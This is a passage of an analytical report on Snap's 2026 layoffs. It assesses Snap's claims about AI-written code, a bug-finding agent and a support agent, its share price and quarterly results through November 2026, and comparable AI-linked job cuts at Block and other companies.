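Snap's shares closed at $6.04 on 15 April, up 7.9% from $5.60 the day before, according to Stock Alarm's price table (2026) and Stoculator's *Snap Inc. (SNAP) NYSE* (2026). News reports gave different figures for the rise, probably because journalists checked the price at different times. Notebookcheck reported a gain of more than 11% before the market opened, and during the day the price ranged from 4% to 10% above the previous close.

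In the Investor Update that day, Snap also gave early results for the first quarter, with revenue up 12% to about $1.529 billion and adjusted EBITDA of about $233 million. It later described the EBITDA figure as "materially favorable" compared with its earlier guidance, so some of the rise in its share price may have been a response to better results rather than to the layoffs.

The shares had also gained 16% over the previous two trading days, from $4.82 to $5.60. Some investors may have been expecting cuts since Irenic's letter, or the whole market may have been rising, and we can't tell which from Snap's share price alone.

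The rise on 15 April added about $740 million to Snap's market value, based on Irenic's count of 1,689 million shares. That equals only about a year and a half of the promised savings. If investors had not already expected Snap's profits to be $500 million a year higher from then on, and the announcement had convinced them, the rise should have been several times larger. The shares had gained 54%, or about $3.6 billion, since 27 March, the date of the price in Irenic's letter. They were still about 25% below their price at the start of the year and well short of even Irenic's lower target of $10.

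## What Snap says AI does in its work, and what its figures measure

In April, Snap gave investors three figures on its use of AI, all on one slide of the Investor Update. It said that AI generated more than 65% of its new code, that a code review agent had found more than 7,500 bugs, and that a support agent answered more than a million questions a month. It did not define any of them. The same slide includes Snap's strongest claim about AI and jobs, that AI gives small teams the "ability to do work that once required much larger organizations".

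Snap gave more figures on its November earnings call, according to a summary by the research company AlphaSense, *Snap Inc Earnings* (2026). The table shows them alongside the figures from Spiegel's September 2025 letter.

| Work | September 2025 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | AI generates about a quarter of code | AI generates over 65% of new code | Merged code changes more than doubled in a year |
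| Checking code | – | Agent has found over 7,500 bugs | Defects per change down over 71% in a year |
| Support | AI handles 67% of customer inquiries | Agent answers over 1 million questions a month | AI search resolves over 92% of advertisers' help sessions; support cases down 35% |
| Moderation | AI does over half of review tasks | – | – |

AI's share of the code is the only measure Snap repeated, and it rose from about a quarter to about two-thirds in seven months. For other work, Snap switched measures, so an outsider can't tell whether AI took over more of the support work after September 2025. None of the figures shows how many hours employees saved or what Snap paid for the AI.

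### Writing code

At a company like Snap, an engineer works out what a software change should do, edits the code, tests it and submits the proposed edits as a pull request. Colleagues and automated tests check the request, and then someone merges it into the shared code the company uses to build its app.

The simplest AI coding tools suggest the next few lines as the engineer types. With a coding agent, the engineer describes a change, and the agent searches the existing code, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The engineer still has to read the result and decide whether to submit it. Snap's 65% figure could include code from both kinds of tool, although an agent that completes a whole change saves far more work than a tool that suggests a few lines.

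The figure also depends on whether Snap counts every line that the AI produced or only the lines that engineers kept and merged. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work. An engineer may need a day to find the one-line fix for a crash that affects only certain phones, while a model can write hundreds of lines of routine tests in a minute. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines still writes all 100 and has AI add 186 lines of tests, AI has generated 65% of the code. The engineer has saved no time, though the extra tests may well be worth having.

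### How much time it could save

The share of working time that AI saves engineers is roughly the share they spend writing code, times the share of that code that AI generates, times the fraction by which AI cuts the time this code takes. If engineers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI halves the time needed for 65% of that code, they save 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.50, or about 10% of their working time.

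Only the 65% comes from Snap. The other two numbers are assumptions, and the answer moves a good deal with them:

| Case | Time spent on work AI helps with | AI's share of that work | Reduction in time | Working time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 65% | 50% | 10% |
| Engineers write less code | 20% | 65% | 50% | 7% |
| Engineers write more code | 50% | 65% | 50% | 16% |
| AI's code needs a lot of correction | 30% | 65% | 20% | 4% |
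| AI's code needs almost no attention | 30% | 65% | 90% | 18% |
| AI also helps with testing and debugging | 60% | 65% | 50% | 20% |

The calculation treats 65% of the code as 65% of the writing time. This overstates the saving if engineers give AI the easier parts. The saving in the starting case also falls by half if engineers spend an extra 5% of their week reviewing code they did not write.

If engineers spend 30% of their week writing code, AI can save at most 19.5% of their time, even if it writes its 65% of the code instantly, because meetings, design and debugging take as long as before. To free 16% of engineers' time, the same percentage as Snap's cut in full-time staff, AI would have to reduce the time spent on its share of the code by 82%. If AI did 65% of a wider set of tasks that filled 60% of the week, a 41% reduction would be enough. The time saved therefore depends heavily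 on whether AI only writes code or also does the work around it, which Snap's 65% figure doesn't measure.

### Twice as many code changes

AlphaSense reports that in November, Snap's engineering teams more than doubled the number of pull requests they merged, which implies a much larger gain than the roughly 11% extra output possible when an engineer saves 10% of working time. To double real output, the same engineers would have to finish each change, including its design, testing and review, in half the time. If the figure is a company total, the gain per engineer was larger still, because Snap had fewer engineers after April. With 16% fewer engineers, doubling the total would require each engineer to merge about 2.4 times as many pull requests.

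Agents may have been doing much of the surrounding work by then. But the number of merged changes can also rise faster than output. Engineers can split one large change into several small ones, which is often good practice because small changes are easier to check. AI also makes it easy to fix minor faults that nobody would have bothered with before. These fixes have some value, but each adds as much to the count as a major new feature.

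Snap also set up squads, narrowed its priorities and laid people off between the autumn of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, and any of these could have affected how many changes its teams merged. A controlled experiment, in which researchers decide at random who may use AI or for which tasks, can separate the effect of AI from the effects of such changes.

The largest such experiment used the same measure as Snap. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies gave a randomly chosen group access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mostly completed code as people typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 6% to 46%, but even the top of that range is less than half the increase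 at Snap.

An experiment by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. People can be quite wrong about how much time AI saves them, which is a reason to want measured hours from a company as well as its managers' impressions.

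METR ran a similar experiment with the tools of late 2025 and no longer found a slowdown. In the results, published in February 2026, developers who had taken part in the first experiment needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less, although neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers had refused to submit tasks they did not want to do without AI.

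If programming tasks like METR's fill 60% of an engineer's week, cutting the time they take by 18% saves 11% of working time, close to the starting case above. Snap's engineers probably had much better agents by November 2026 than the developers in any of these experiments, so their output could really have doubled, but Snap would need to publish more than a count of merged changes to show it.

### Bugs and defects

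A code review agent runs when an engineer submits a pull request. It reads the edited lines and the surrounding code, looks for mistakes such as a missing check or a security hole, and leaves comments. The engineer can fix the problem or dismiss the comment.

Snap did not say how long its agent took to find the 7,500 bugs. It had more than 2,600 people in engineering roles at the end of 2025, so that is fewer than three bugs per engineer, which would be a lot for one month but very little for a year. Snap also did not say how many of the bugs were serious, how many of the agent's comments were false alarms, or how many of the bugs human reviewers and automated tests would have caught anyway. Some of the bugs were probably in code that AI had written. Finding those reduces the problems caused by using AI to write code, but it does not save any of the work people did before.

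The fall in defects per change is better evidence, especially together with the number of changes. Suppose Snap's engineers used to merge 100 changes containing 10 defects. If the number of changes exactly doubled and defects per change fell by exactly 71%, they would now merge 200 changes containing 5.8 defects, 42% fewer than before. Smaller changes can't explain all of this, because splitting every change in two would have halved defects per change but left the total at 10.

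If Snap counted defects the same way in both years, it probably did release fewer of them. Part of the improvement may come from the rewrite of unreliable software that Spiegel promised in September 2025. If Snap compared this year's changes with last year's before users had run both for equally long, the newer ones would also look better than they are, because users would have had less time to find their faults.

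### Support questions

A support agent typically searches a company's help articles for passages that match the question and writes an answer from them. Some agents can also look up the customer's account or carry out simple requests, and they pass the conversation to a person when they can't help.

A million questions a month is about one for every thousand monthly Snapchat users. How much work the agent saves depends on how many of those questions a person would otherwise have answered. If an employee would have spent five minutes on each, the agent does about 83,000 hours of work a month, equal to nearly 600 people working 140 hours each. If nine in ten users would have found the answer themselves or given up, it replaces the work of about 60 people. Companies often hire outside contractors for customer support. If Snap did, much of the saving would not appear in its full-time headcount.

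Snap's slide also gives only the number of questions the agent answered. A user who gets a wrong answer and asks again adds two questions to the count.

Snap reported that its AI search resolved over 92% of advertisers' help sessions and that support cases fell by 35%. Both figures could be true even if the old help center already resolved most sessions. Suppose AI search now resolves 92 of every 100 sessions and the other 8 become support cases. If cases have fallen by 35% and the number of sessions has not changed, about 12 of every 100 sessions became cases before, so the old help center resolved about 88% without the new search.

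The 35% is therefore the more useful figure, but it also has gaps. If Snap had gained advertisers, the number of cases per advertiser fell by more than 35%. But AI probably resolves the easy questions first, so the remaining cases take longer on average and the support staff's work fell by less than 35%. Advertisers may also have opened fewer cases because the ad software had improved or Snap had made it harder to reach a person.

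### The three squad projects

In the April memo, Spiegel wrote that squads using AI had made "meaningful progress" on Snapchat+, the ad platform and the infrastructure of Snap Lite. He did not say how many people worked on these projects, how long the work took or how much AI had contributed. Snap's published results can show whether each project was going well, but not whether a small team with AI did what a larger team would have done without it.

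Snap's non-advertising revenue, which comes mainly from subscriptions, rose 87% to $285 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Q1 2026 Investor Letter* (2026). The number of subscribers grew from 24 million at the end of 2025 to more than 30 million by November 2026 (Bell, 2026, *Snap has more than 30 million paid subscribers*). But Snapchat+, one of Snap's subscription plans, already had about 15 million subscribers when Spiegel proposed the squads in September 2025. The later totals also include people who pay for storage or for Lens+, a plan with extra visual effects. Some of these effects use AI, so AI may have helped Snap more by giving it something to sell than by speeding up its engineers.

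The most detailed results are for the ad platform and come from the November call. They compare the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, for campaigns aimed at purchases.

| Campaigns aimed at | Number of purchases | Advertiser's cost per purchase | Snap's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases in apps | More than doubled | −24% | +54% |
| Purchases on websites | +31% | −15% | +11% |

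The figures are consistent with one another. For websites, 1.31 times as many purchases at 0.85 times the cost per purchase gives 1.11 times the revenue. Advertisers got more for their money and spent more, which is what a better ad platform should achieve. But total advertising revenue grew by only 4%, because large brands cut their spending.

AlphaSense reports one gain that Snap linked directly to AI, a rise of more than 2.5% in purchases on advertisers' websites. Better AI product recommendations and software that recognizes several interests in the same user helped to produce it. This AI is part of the product and chooses what users see. AI Sponsored Snaps, in which users chat with a brand's AI agent, are also part of the product. PPC Land's *Snap Q1 2026 revenue up 12% to $1.53B* (2026) called them a departure from standard display and video ads. Such products can bring in more money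 regardless of how many people it takes to build them. Spiegel's claim about squads concerns the AI tools that employees use to build products, and Snap gave no separate evidence for those tools.

Spiegel credited a squad with making Snap Lite's infrastructure more efficient. Snap did not explain the name in the memo or the Investor Update, but it probably refers to the cheaper service that Snap had been testing in regions where it earned little. If so, any savings should eventually show up in Snap's infrastructure costs. In April Snap kept its 2026 forecast for those costs at $1.6 billion to $1.65 billion, and by November it had raised the forecast to $1.65 billion to $1.66 billion.

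Snap also had more users to serve. *15 Years at Snap Inc* (Spiegel, 2026) reported 493 million daily users for the second quarter. The November forecast works out at about $414 million a quarter, or $0.84 per daily user, down from $0.86 in the last quarter of 2025. The 2% fall is small, but it is a worldwide average, and the cost per user could have fallen further in the regions that the project covers. New AI features may also have pushed costs up elsewhere.

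### Spiegel on AI after the layoffs

In a podcast interview in April, Spiegel called AI "probably the best thing that's ever happened" to Snap and said it wrote two-thirds of the company's code, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Snap CEO praises AI for writing two-thirds of the company's code*. He was rounding the figure from the Investor Update. In neither remark did he explain how Snap had decided that it could manage with about 1,000 fewer people.

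He was less optimistic about how the public would receive AI. On *Lenny's Podcast* about two weeks after the layoffs, he predicted "a huge amount of societal pushback" against the changes AI was bringing and complained that technology leaders expected people to adopt new tools blindly. He wanted the industry to make sure its tools served humanity's goals as well as business goals. He also saw a dilemma for executives, who had to warn people about a dangerous, fast-moving technology without frightening everyone.

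Snap (2026) recommended three of the interviews to investors in a newsletter. It said they covered the design of Snapchat, how the app differs from social media, the company's record of innovation, and Specs. It did not mention smaller teams or the use of AI in Snap's own work, although it had told the same investors a few weeks earlier that AI was transforming how the company operated.

The research company EMARKETER was more cautious than Snap about what AI had achieved so far. In *Snap leans on AI to trim staff, boost ad efficiency*, it placed Snap among technology firms cutting staff in anticipation of efficiency gains that "have yet to fully materialize", and warned that cutting too deeply could limit innovation and damage morale. Snap's November figures on code and support cases are evidence that some gains followed, but Snap published them seven months after deciding on the layoffs.

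In his September 2026 letter to staff, Spiegel wrote that Snap's business was "so much stronger than some people may think." Hutchinson (2026), in *Snap CEO discusses ad development and AI*, reported that Spiegel saw a large opportunity in models that use the sequence of a user's actions to predict what that person may want to do or buy next. Digital advertising mostly relies on clearer signs of interest, such as a search for a product. People use Snapchat mainly to talk to friends and give fewer such signs, so a model that doesn't need them would be more useful to Snap than to a search engine.

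## What happened to Snap afterwards, May to November 2026

Snap reported results three times between May and November 2026. Its workforce shrank, and it made a net profit sooner than its managers had predicted, but its spending kept growing. By late November, its shares had lost far more than they had gained on the day of the layoffs.

### From 5,381 employees to 4,723

Snap was still adding staff while it planned the layoffs. Its full-time headcount rose by 120 in the first quarter, to 5,381 at the end of March, and Spiegel later told employees that the company had spent several months reviewing the work it needed to do. In May, Snap told investors that its first-quarter personnel costs were 7% higher than a year earlier.

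Snap (2026) reported in its second-quarter results on 3 August that headcount had fallen by 658, or 12%, to 4,723 by the end of June. The planned 16% cut would have removed about 861 people and left about 4,520, so Snap still had some 200 more employees than planned. Some of them were probably abroad, where Snap had warned that consultation could last into the third quarter or longer. New hires also offset some of the departures. For example, Snap spent $26 million on acquisitions during the quarter, which may have brought in staff.

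Snap's workforce was back almost exactly at its previous low of about 4,730, reached in mid-2024 after that year's layoffs. With nearly the same number of people, Snap took in about 30% more revenue in the second quarter of 2026 than it had two years earlier. But much of this gain in revenue per employee came from subscriptions, and a subscription business can add customers without adding many staff.

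### What the layoffs cost

Snap recorded $128.5 million in restructuring charges in the second quarter, near the top of the range it had given in April. PPC Land (2026) took its breakdown of the charges from Snap's quarterly report to the market regulator.

| By type | $ million | By function | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severance and related | 74.4 | Research and development | 48.5 |
| Other, mainly ending leases | 27.6 | General and administrative | 42.0 |
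| Pay in shares | 26.5 | Sales and marketing | 29.4 |
| | | Cost of revenue | 8.6 |
| Total | 128.5 | Total | 128.5 |

Research and development accounts for only 38% of the charges, although just over half of Snap's employees had engineering roles. The cost of ending leases may distort that share. If Snap booked all of that cost under general and administrative, research and development accounts for 48% of the remaining charges, which is close to what an evenly spread cut would produce.

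The severance figure also gives a better estimate of the departing employees' earnings. If all of it covered four months' pay, they had earned about $223 million a year in cash. Pay in shares brings the total to about $390 million, still well short of the $500 million a year that Snap said it would save.

Snap expected any remaining charges to be immaterial.

### A profit ahead of schedule

The first-quarter results, published on 6 May, cover the period before the layoffs. Snap had a net loss of $89 million, compared with $140 million a year earlier. In its letter to investors, Snap said that it and Perplexity had "amicably ended the relationship" during the quarter, so Snap could no longer count on the $400 million that Perplexity was to pay over a year for a place in the app. The amount was almost as much as Snap hoped to save by the restructuring.

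In the second quarter Snap's net loss grew to $164 million, but without the restructuring charges it would have been about $35 million. Revenue rose by 19% to $1,599 million, well above the top of Snap's forecast, $1,550 million. Some of this was due to timing. The football World Cup began in June, and the chief financial officer, Doug Hott, said it had brought in extra advertising. The year-earlier quarter was also easy to beat, because Snap's ad platform had been in trouble then.

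Hott told investors on the August call that they could expect "sustained positive net income beginning in 2027", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *Snap Inc (SNAP) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Snap made $56 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $104 million a year earlier.

The forecast was about sustained profit, so one profitable quarter does not contradict it. Snap had also made money in the last quarter of 2025 before returning to losses. But the fourth quarter of 2026 should be better than the third. Snap projected adjusted EBITDA of $490 million to $525 million for the quarter. In the third quarter, adjusted EBITDA was $327 million higher than net income. If that gap stays the same, fourth-quarter net income will be between $163 million and $198 million. Snap lost $197 million over the first nine months, so it could finish 2026 close to break-even. Without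 the cost of the layoffs, the year would then be profitable.

### How much of the gain came from the layoffs

Snap's adjusted costs are its revenue minus its adjusted EBITDA. They exclude share-based pay and the restructuring charges. The table compares each quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025, and the last row uses Snap's forecast.

| 2026 | Revenue, $ million | Change in a year | Adjusted costs, $ million | Change in a year | Net income, $ million |
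|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1,529 | +166 | 1,295 | +41 | −89 |
| Second quarter | 1,599 | +254 | 1,349 | +46 | −164 |
| Third quarter | 1,720 | +213 | 1,337 | +12 | +56 |
| Fourth quarter (forecast) | 1,950 to 1,985 | +234 to +269 | 1,460 | +101 | – |

Snap's adjusted costs did not fall below the previous year's level in any quarter. In the third quarter, the first full one after the layoffs, they were $12 million higher than a year earlier and $42 million higher than in the first quarter. Adjusted EBITDA improved by $201 million from a year earlier because revenue grew by $213 million. AlphaSense reports that subscriptions and other non-advertising revenue grew by 84% and advertising revenue by 4%, which suggests that about three-quarters of the revenue growth came from outside advertising.

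The layoffs contributed to Snap's third-quarter net income of $56 million. The pay of the people laid off comes to about $390 million a year, or $97 million a quarter. If the net departures had stopped at the 658 recorded by the end of June, the saving would be about $76 million a quarter. With those employees still on the payroll and everything else unchanged, Snap would have had a net loss of roughly $20 million to $40 million in the quarter. Using Snap's own figure of $500 million a year, the loss would have been about $70 million.

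By the same estimate, the layoffs accounted for between half and three-fifths of the $160 million improvement in net income over the year. The rest came from revenue growing faster than other costs, and Snap seems to have needed both the layoffs and the revenue growth to make a profit. Telecompaper's *Snap moves to net profit in Q3* (2026) linked the early profit to the restructuring, while dpa-AFX's *Snap Swings To Q3 Profit; Revenue Rises 14%* (2026) credited it largely to higher revenue.

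The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that everything else would have stayed the same. If Snap had kept the extra staff, it might have spent less elsewhere, in which case the layoffs made a smaller difference.

### Where the savings went

As early as August, Hott gave the layoffs much of the credit for Snap's second-quarter results, in which revenue grew by 19% and costs by only 4%. He said this "comes a lot from the restructuring" at the start of the quarter. A breakdown of the costs does not support him. Infrastructure, payments to content and developer partners, and advertising partner and other costs together rose from $650 million to $656 million. Within that total, payments to content and developer partners fell by $37 million, in line with Spiegel's plan of September 2025 to change how Snap shared revenue with creators and publishers. The remaining costs were adjusted operating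 expenses, which the layoffs should have reduced. They rose by 6%, from $654 million a year earlier to about $693 million, which was faster than the growth in total costs.

Adjusted operating expenses had also risen since the first quarter, when they were $633 million. Snap usually spends more in spring than in winter, but the increase was $60 million, compared with about $34 million between the same two quarters of 2025. The layoffs were in effect for only part of the second quarter, which explains some of the increase. Most of the departures were in effect for the whole third quarter, yet a gross margin of 62% implies that adjusted operating expenses were still between $680 million and $700 million.

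Snap's accounts show roughly where the money went. The figures here follow standard accounting, include pay in shares and leave out the restructuring charges.

| Spending, $ million | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 478 | 494 | +15 |
| Sales and marketing | 239 | 269 | +30 |
| General and administrative | 221 | 219 | −1 |

Snap presented its new glasses, Specs, to the public in June, so promoting them may explain part of the rise in marketing costs, and developing them may explain part of the rise in research costs. Snap has not published what it spent on either.

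Snap had expected this, and in August it repeated its forecast of about $2.75 billion in adjusted operating expenses for the whole year. It had spent $1,326 million in the first half, which left an average of about $712 million for each of the last two quarters, 12% more than it spent in the quarter before the layoffs. Snap measured the savings against the $3 billion it had once planned to spend. They paid for growth in other spending and did not make the company cheaper to run.

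Snap's stock-based compensation, excluding the portion related to the layoffs, fell modestly to $237 million in the second quarter, from $250 million in the first and $252 million a year earlier. The fall may not last, because Snap kept its full-year forecast at about $1.05 billion, which allows for $270 million to $280 million in each of the last two quarters.

Snap had also promised its employees 199 million shares in stock awards, 38% more than a year earlier, while its workforce had shrunk by 9%. That is about 42,000 shares per employee, up from 28,000. The low share price is one reason for the increase. Snap may also have used larger awards to keep people from leaving after the layoffs, as companies often do, but it has not said so.

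### Specs and more computing for AI

Snap unveiled the consumer version of Specs at the Augmented World Expo in June and began taking orders. The glasses cost $2,195, with a refundable deposit of $200, and Snap planned to ship them in the autumn to buyers in the United States, Britain and France. It scheduled a launch event in Los Angeles for 16 September.

Analysts repeatedly questioned Spiegel about the glasses on the August call. Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson, a research firm, asked why it made financial sense for a company of Snap's size to build them on its own when Apple, Meta and Alphabet were working on competing products. Spiegel replied that Snap had entered social media late but was the first mover this time, and that the business could be enormous even at a small fraction of smartphone sales. He did not describe how it would pay for itself. He said mass-market adoption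 would come towards the end of the decade, once the glasses became lighter and cheaper.

When Richard Greenfield of LightShed Partners asked how many people had ordered Specs, Spiegel said there was huge interest but gave no number. If Irenic was right that Specs cost Snap about $500 million a year, the company would have to sell almost 230,000 pairs a year to bring in that much revenue, before manufacturing costs. Spiegel said nothing to suggest that sales would reach that level soon.

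Snap included the cost of its Specs glasses in its forecast for operating expenses and said it would invest faster or slower depending on the progress of the product, its developers and its finances. In practice, this meant Snap could spend money saved on staff on the glasses.

In August Snap also raised its forecast for 2026 infrastructure costs by $50 million, to between $1.65 billion and $1.70 billion, mainly to pay for AI and machine learning in its advertising business. Hott described the increase as flexibility that Snap might not fully need, and by November the company expected to use little of it. The increase is poor evidence that Snap was replacing employees with computing power, because it was small compared with the promised savings and Snap linked it to selling ads.

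### What became of Irenic's demands

Snap had made a cut of about the size Irenic wanted, but it did not follow most of the fund's other advice. Specs was still a wholly owned subsidiary in August. When Ross Sandler of Barclays asked Spiegel whether Snap had ruled out turning it into a company outside Snap, Spiegel talked about product quality and developers instead of answering. Snap's balance sheet for June still listed the class A shares as non-voting.

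Irenic had called Perplexity the wrong partner for Snap. The partnership ended, but Snap reported no deal with any of the three AI companies the fund preferred.

Snap spent $601 million buying back shares in the first half of 2026, more than the $407 million of cash that the business generated after buying equipment. Irenic had proposed spending $5.8 billion over three years to shrink the number of shares by almost a quarter. Snap was mostly trying to stop the number from growing, but it still rose 3.8% in the year to the end of September, to about 1.93 billion including shares promised to employees. Snap planned a new programme from 2027 to offset further dilution and keep the total stable.

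Spiegel and Hott also adopted a goal that an activist investor might propose, to increase free cash flow per share. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after buying equipment. It does not fully measure what the layoffs saved, because wages paid in shares do not reduce it. Those wages do increase the number of shares it is divided by, but only gradually, or not at all if Snap spends cash on buying the shares back.

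### Signs of damage

Snap lost an eighth of its employees in three months, but Spiegel said in August that major reliability problems had fallen by 57% in a year. Snap has not defined a major problem, and some of the people who left had worked there for part of that year, but the figure is at least some evidence against an obvious decline in the app.

Support is harder to judge. By August Snap's AI agent was answering about 3.9 million questions a month, up from over a million in April, and Spiegel said that support tickets had fallen by 62% since the start of the year. That might mean users were getting answers faster or that they were giving up, and Snap published nothing on how satisfied they were.

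On the same call, Spiegel estimated how much working time AI had saved, which the April presentation had not done. He said the AI code reviewer examined 90% of proposed code changes and had saved engineers about 30,000 hours, but he did not say over what period. At 1,800 hours per person, that is a year's work for about 17 people, far fewer than the hundreds who left, though the estimate covers only code review.

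Snap's daily users worldwide rose from 483 million in the first quarter to 493 million in the second. North America had 92 million in both quarters, a pause in its long decline. Growth weakened in the third quarter, when Snap reported 977 million monthly users, just 6 million more than in the second. *Snapchat posts modest user increase in Q3* (Hutchinson, 2026) found that growth in daily users had stalled in nearly every market.

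The layoffs probably did not cause this. Snap's *Q3 2025 Investor Letter* (2025) had already warned that charging for more features and spending less on growth would hurt engagement, and the number of users in North America began to fall long before April 2026. A shortage of product staff would also take time to show, because users react to what a team releases. If Snap cut too deeply, the effect may appear in 2027.

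Starting with its results for the first quarter of 2027, Snap plans to make monthly users its main measure of audience and to calculate revenue per user from them. Someone who opens Snapchat once in 30 days counts as much in that total as someone who uses it every day, so changes in how often people use the app may be harder to see. Snap argued that the longer period better reflects the size of its community and that the ratio of daily to monthly use had been stable.

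Brand advertising, which large companies buy to make a product known rather than to prompt an immediate purchase, declined from a year earlier in the third quarter and was the weakest part of the business. Ronan Harris, the chief commercial officer, blamed lower spending by makers of packaged consumer goods in the United States and the Middle East. Such customers usually buy through sales staff, and the charges show that Snap cut sales and marketing jobs, so the layoffs could have made the decline worse. But the timing gives little support to either explanation, because Snap had reported better business with large North American advertisers in the second quarter, just after the cuts, and had struggled with the same customers throughout 2025.

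### Lenders were pleased, shareholders were not

Over the summer, S&P Global Ratings raised Snap's credit rating from B+ to BB−, citing better operating results and cash flow. Both ratings are speculative grade, but the higher one means that S&P saw less risk of default.

Shareholders care more about growth, and Snap was far behind on that. Its advertising revenue rose by 9% in the second quarter, while Meta's rose by 27% and that of the discussion site Reddit by 64%. Snap's shares closed at $6.04 on the day of the layoffs. *Snap Is Down 32% in 2026* (Moadel, 2026) reported that they were down 32% for the year by 1 October, which puts them at about $5.50. Moadel also pointed to legal uncertainty. Snap had settled a school district's lawsuit in June, and more trials were due from October.

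Snap's shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading following its third-quarter results on 4 November, even though it reported a profit. Revenue was within Snap's own forecast, but both revenue and daily users were below analysts' expectations, according to *Q3營收不及預期 Snap股後重挫* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. *Snap-Aktie* (Fóri, 2026) reported that analysts had lowered a price target to $5. Citigroup cut its target from $6.75 to $6.00 and stayed neutral on the shares, according to *Snap (NYSE:SNAP) Stock Price Target Lowered at Citigroup* (Lincoln, 2026). Citigroup's new target was 20.7% above the last closing price, which implies a close of about $4.97.

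Five Snap insiders (executives, directors or others who must disclose their trades) sold $13.3 million of shares between 9 and 16 November, according to Earnings Feed's *SNAP*. The sales are weak evidence of what they thought of the company, because executives receive much of their pay in shares and often sell to cover tax or on a schedule fixed months in advance.

On 20 November the shares fell another 11%, to $4.55 just after the market closed. Snap's filings that week, all notices of planned share sales, do not explain the drop. The shares were now 25% below their close on the day Snap announced the layoffs, a loss of about $2.5 billion in market value using Irenic's share count. They were slightly below the $4.60 they had reached on 31 March, the day Irenic published its letter, and less than half the lower of Irenic's two price targets.

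## Other companies that cited AI when they cut staff in 2026

Snap was one of several technology companies that cited AI when they cut jobs in early 2026, but they didn't all mean the same thing. A company may say that AI already does work its employees used to do, that it expects AI to do that work later, or that it needs the money to pay for AI. AI has replaced employees by the time they leave only in the first case. A company that needs money for AI may be cutting jobs that AI can't do.

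| Company | Announced in 2026 | Jobs | Share of staff | What it said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 26 February | Over 4,000 | Over 40% | AI tools let a much smaller team do more |
| Atlassian | 11 March | About 1,600 | 10% | The savings help pay for AI, which also changes how many people some areas need |
| Snap | 15 April | About 1,000 | 16% of full-time staff | Small teams using AI can do the work of larger ones |
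| Meta | 23 April | About 8,000 | 10% | The savings offset "other investments", mostly in AI |

### Block says AI already does the work

Jack Dorsey, chief executive of Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, told shareholders that "a significantly smaller team" using the company's AI tools could do more and do it better (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). Block's shares closed at $54.53 that day and rose to nearly $69 in after-hours trading.

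Block's employees had been using goose, an AI agent the company built, for about 18 months when its chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, spoke to Estrada (2026) for *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. Ahuja said that productivity per engineer had risen by 40% since September, and that a team had built a model for judging lending risk in a fraction of the three months it used to take. If every engineer produced 40% more, Block could have made the same amount of software with 29% fewer engineers. That would be a large reduction, but it is well short of the cut Block made, and the 40% figure doesn't cover staff outside engineering.

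Critics said Block had simply hired too many people. Ahuja told them to "look at the data" on gross profit per employee. That figure was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while the workforce grew to around 13,000. It then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million for 2026.

The last of these numbers is no evidence about AI. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18% while it cut its staff from about 10,000 to 6,000, which would nearly double gross profit per employee (1.18 / 0.6 = 1.97) whatever the reason for the layoffs. The earlier rise is more interesting, but Block was shrinking then too. The drop from 13,000 employees to 10,000 alone raised the figure by 30%. The rest came from higher gross profit, to which Block's expansion into lending may have contributed as much as AI.

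Dorsey conceded that Block had over-hired during the pandemic, partly by running separate organizations for Square and Cash App, but said it had corrected this in 2024. Block was still cutting staff in early 2026, before it gave AI as the reason. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported on 7 February that the company was warning hundreds of employees during their annual reviews that they might lose their jobs. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) traced the restructuring to 2024 and noted that Block's share price had lagged.

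It is also unclear how carefully Block matched jobs to what AI could do. Ahuja described a two-year process in which managers planned the cuts from the bottom up, without a target percentage. But Fortune reported in April that Dorsey said the decision had gone from idea to execution in three weeks. He had kept some extra staff in case of mistakes, and he admitted that the company had made mistakes. Within weeks, Block rehired about four of the 4,000 people it had laid off, one of whom said that managers had blamed a "clerical error" (Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026)). That is too few rehires to show that the cut was a mistake.

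Block's gross profit rose 22% in the third quarter, to $3.24 billion, and the company raised its forecast for the year. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, credited Cash App and steady consumer spending. The results show that Block could grow with far fewer people, at least for two quarters, but not whether AI made up for the missing staff or Block had never needed them. Irenic had held Block up to Snap as a model only a month after Dorsey's announcement, before there were any results.

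Block estimated that cutting 4,000 jobs would save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200,000 to $225,000 per job. Snap's savings target works out to $500,000 per person. The gap is another reason to think that Snap's target includes more than the pay of the people who left, though they may have been better paid than Block's staff, and Block may have left pay in shares out of its figure.

Dorsey had justified one very large cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. On 4 November Block began another round, in customer support, risk and training content, but did not disclose how many jobs it was cutting. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting, quoted an internal message that referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not mention AI.

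### Atlassian and Meta needed money for it

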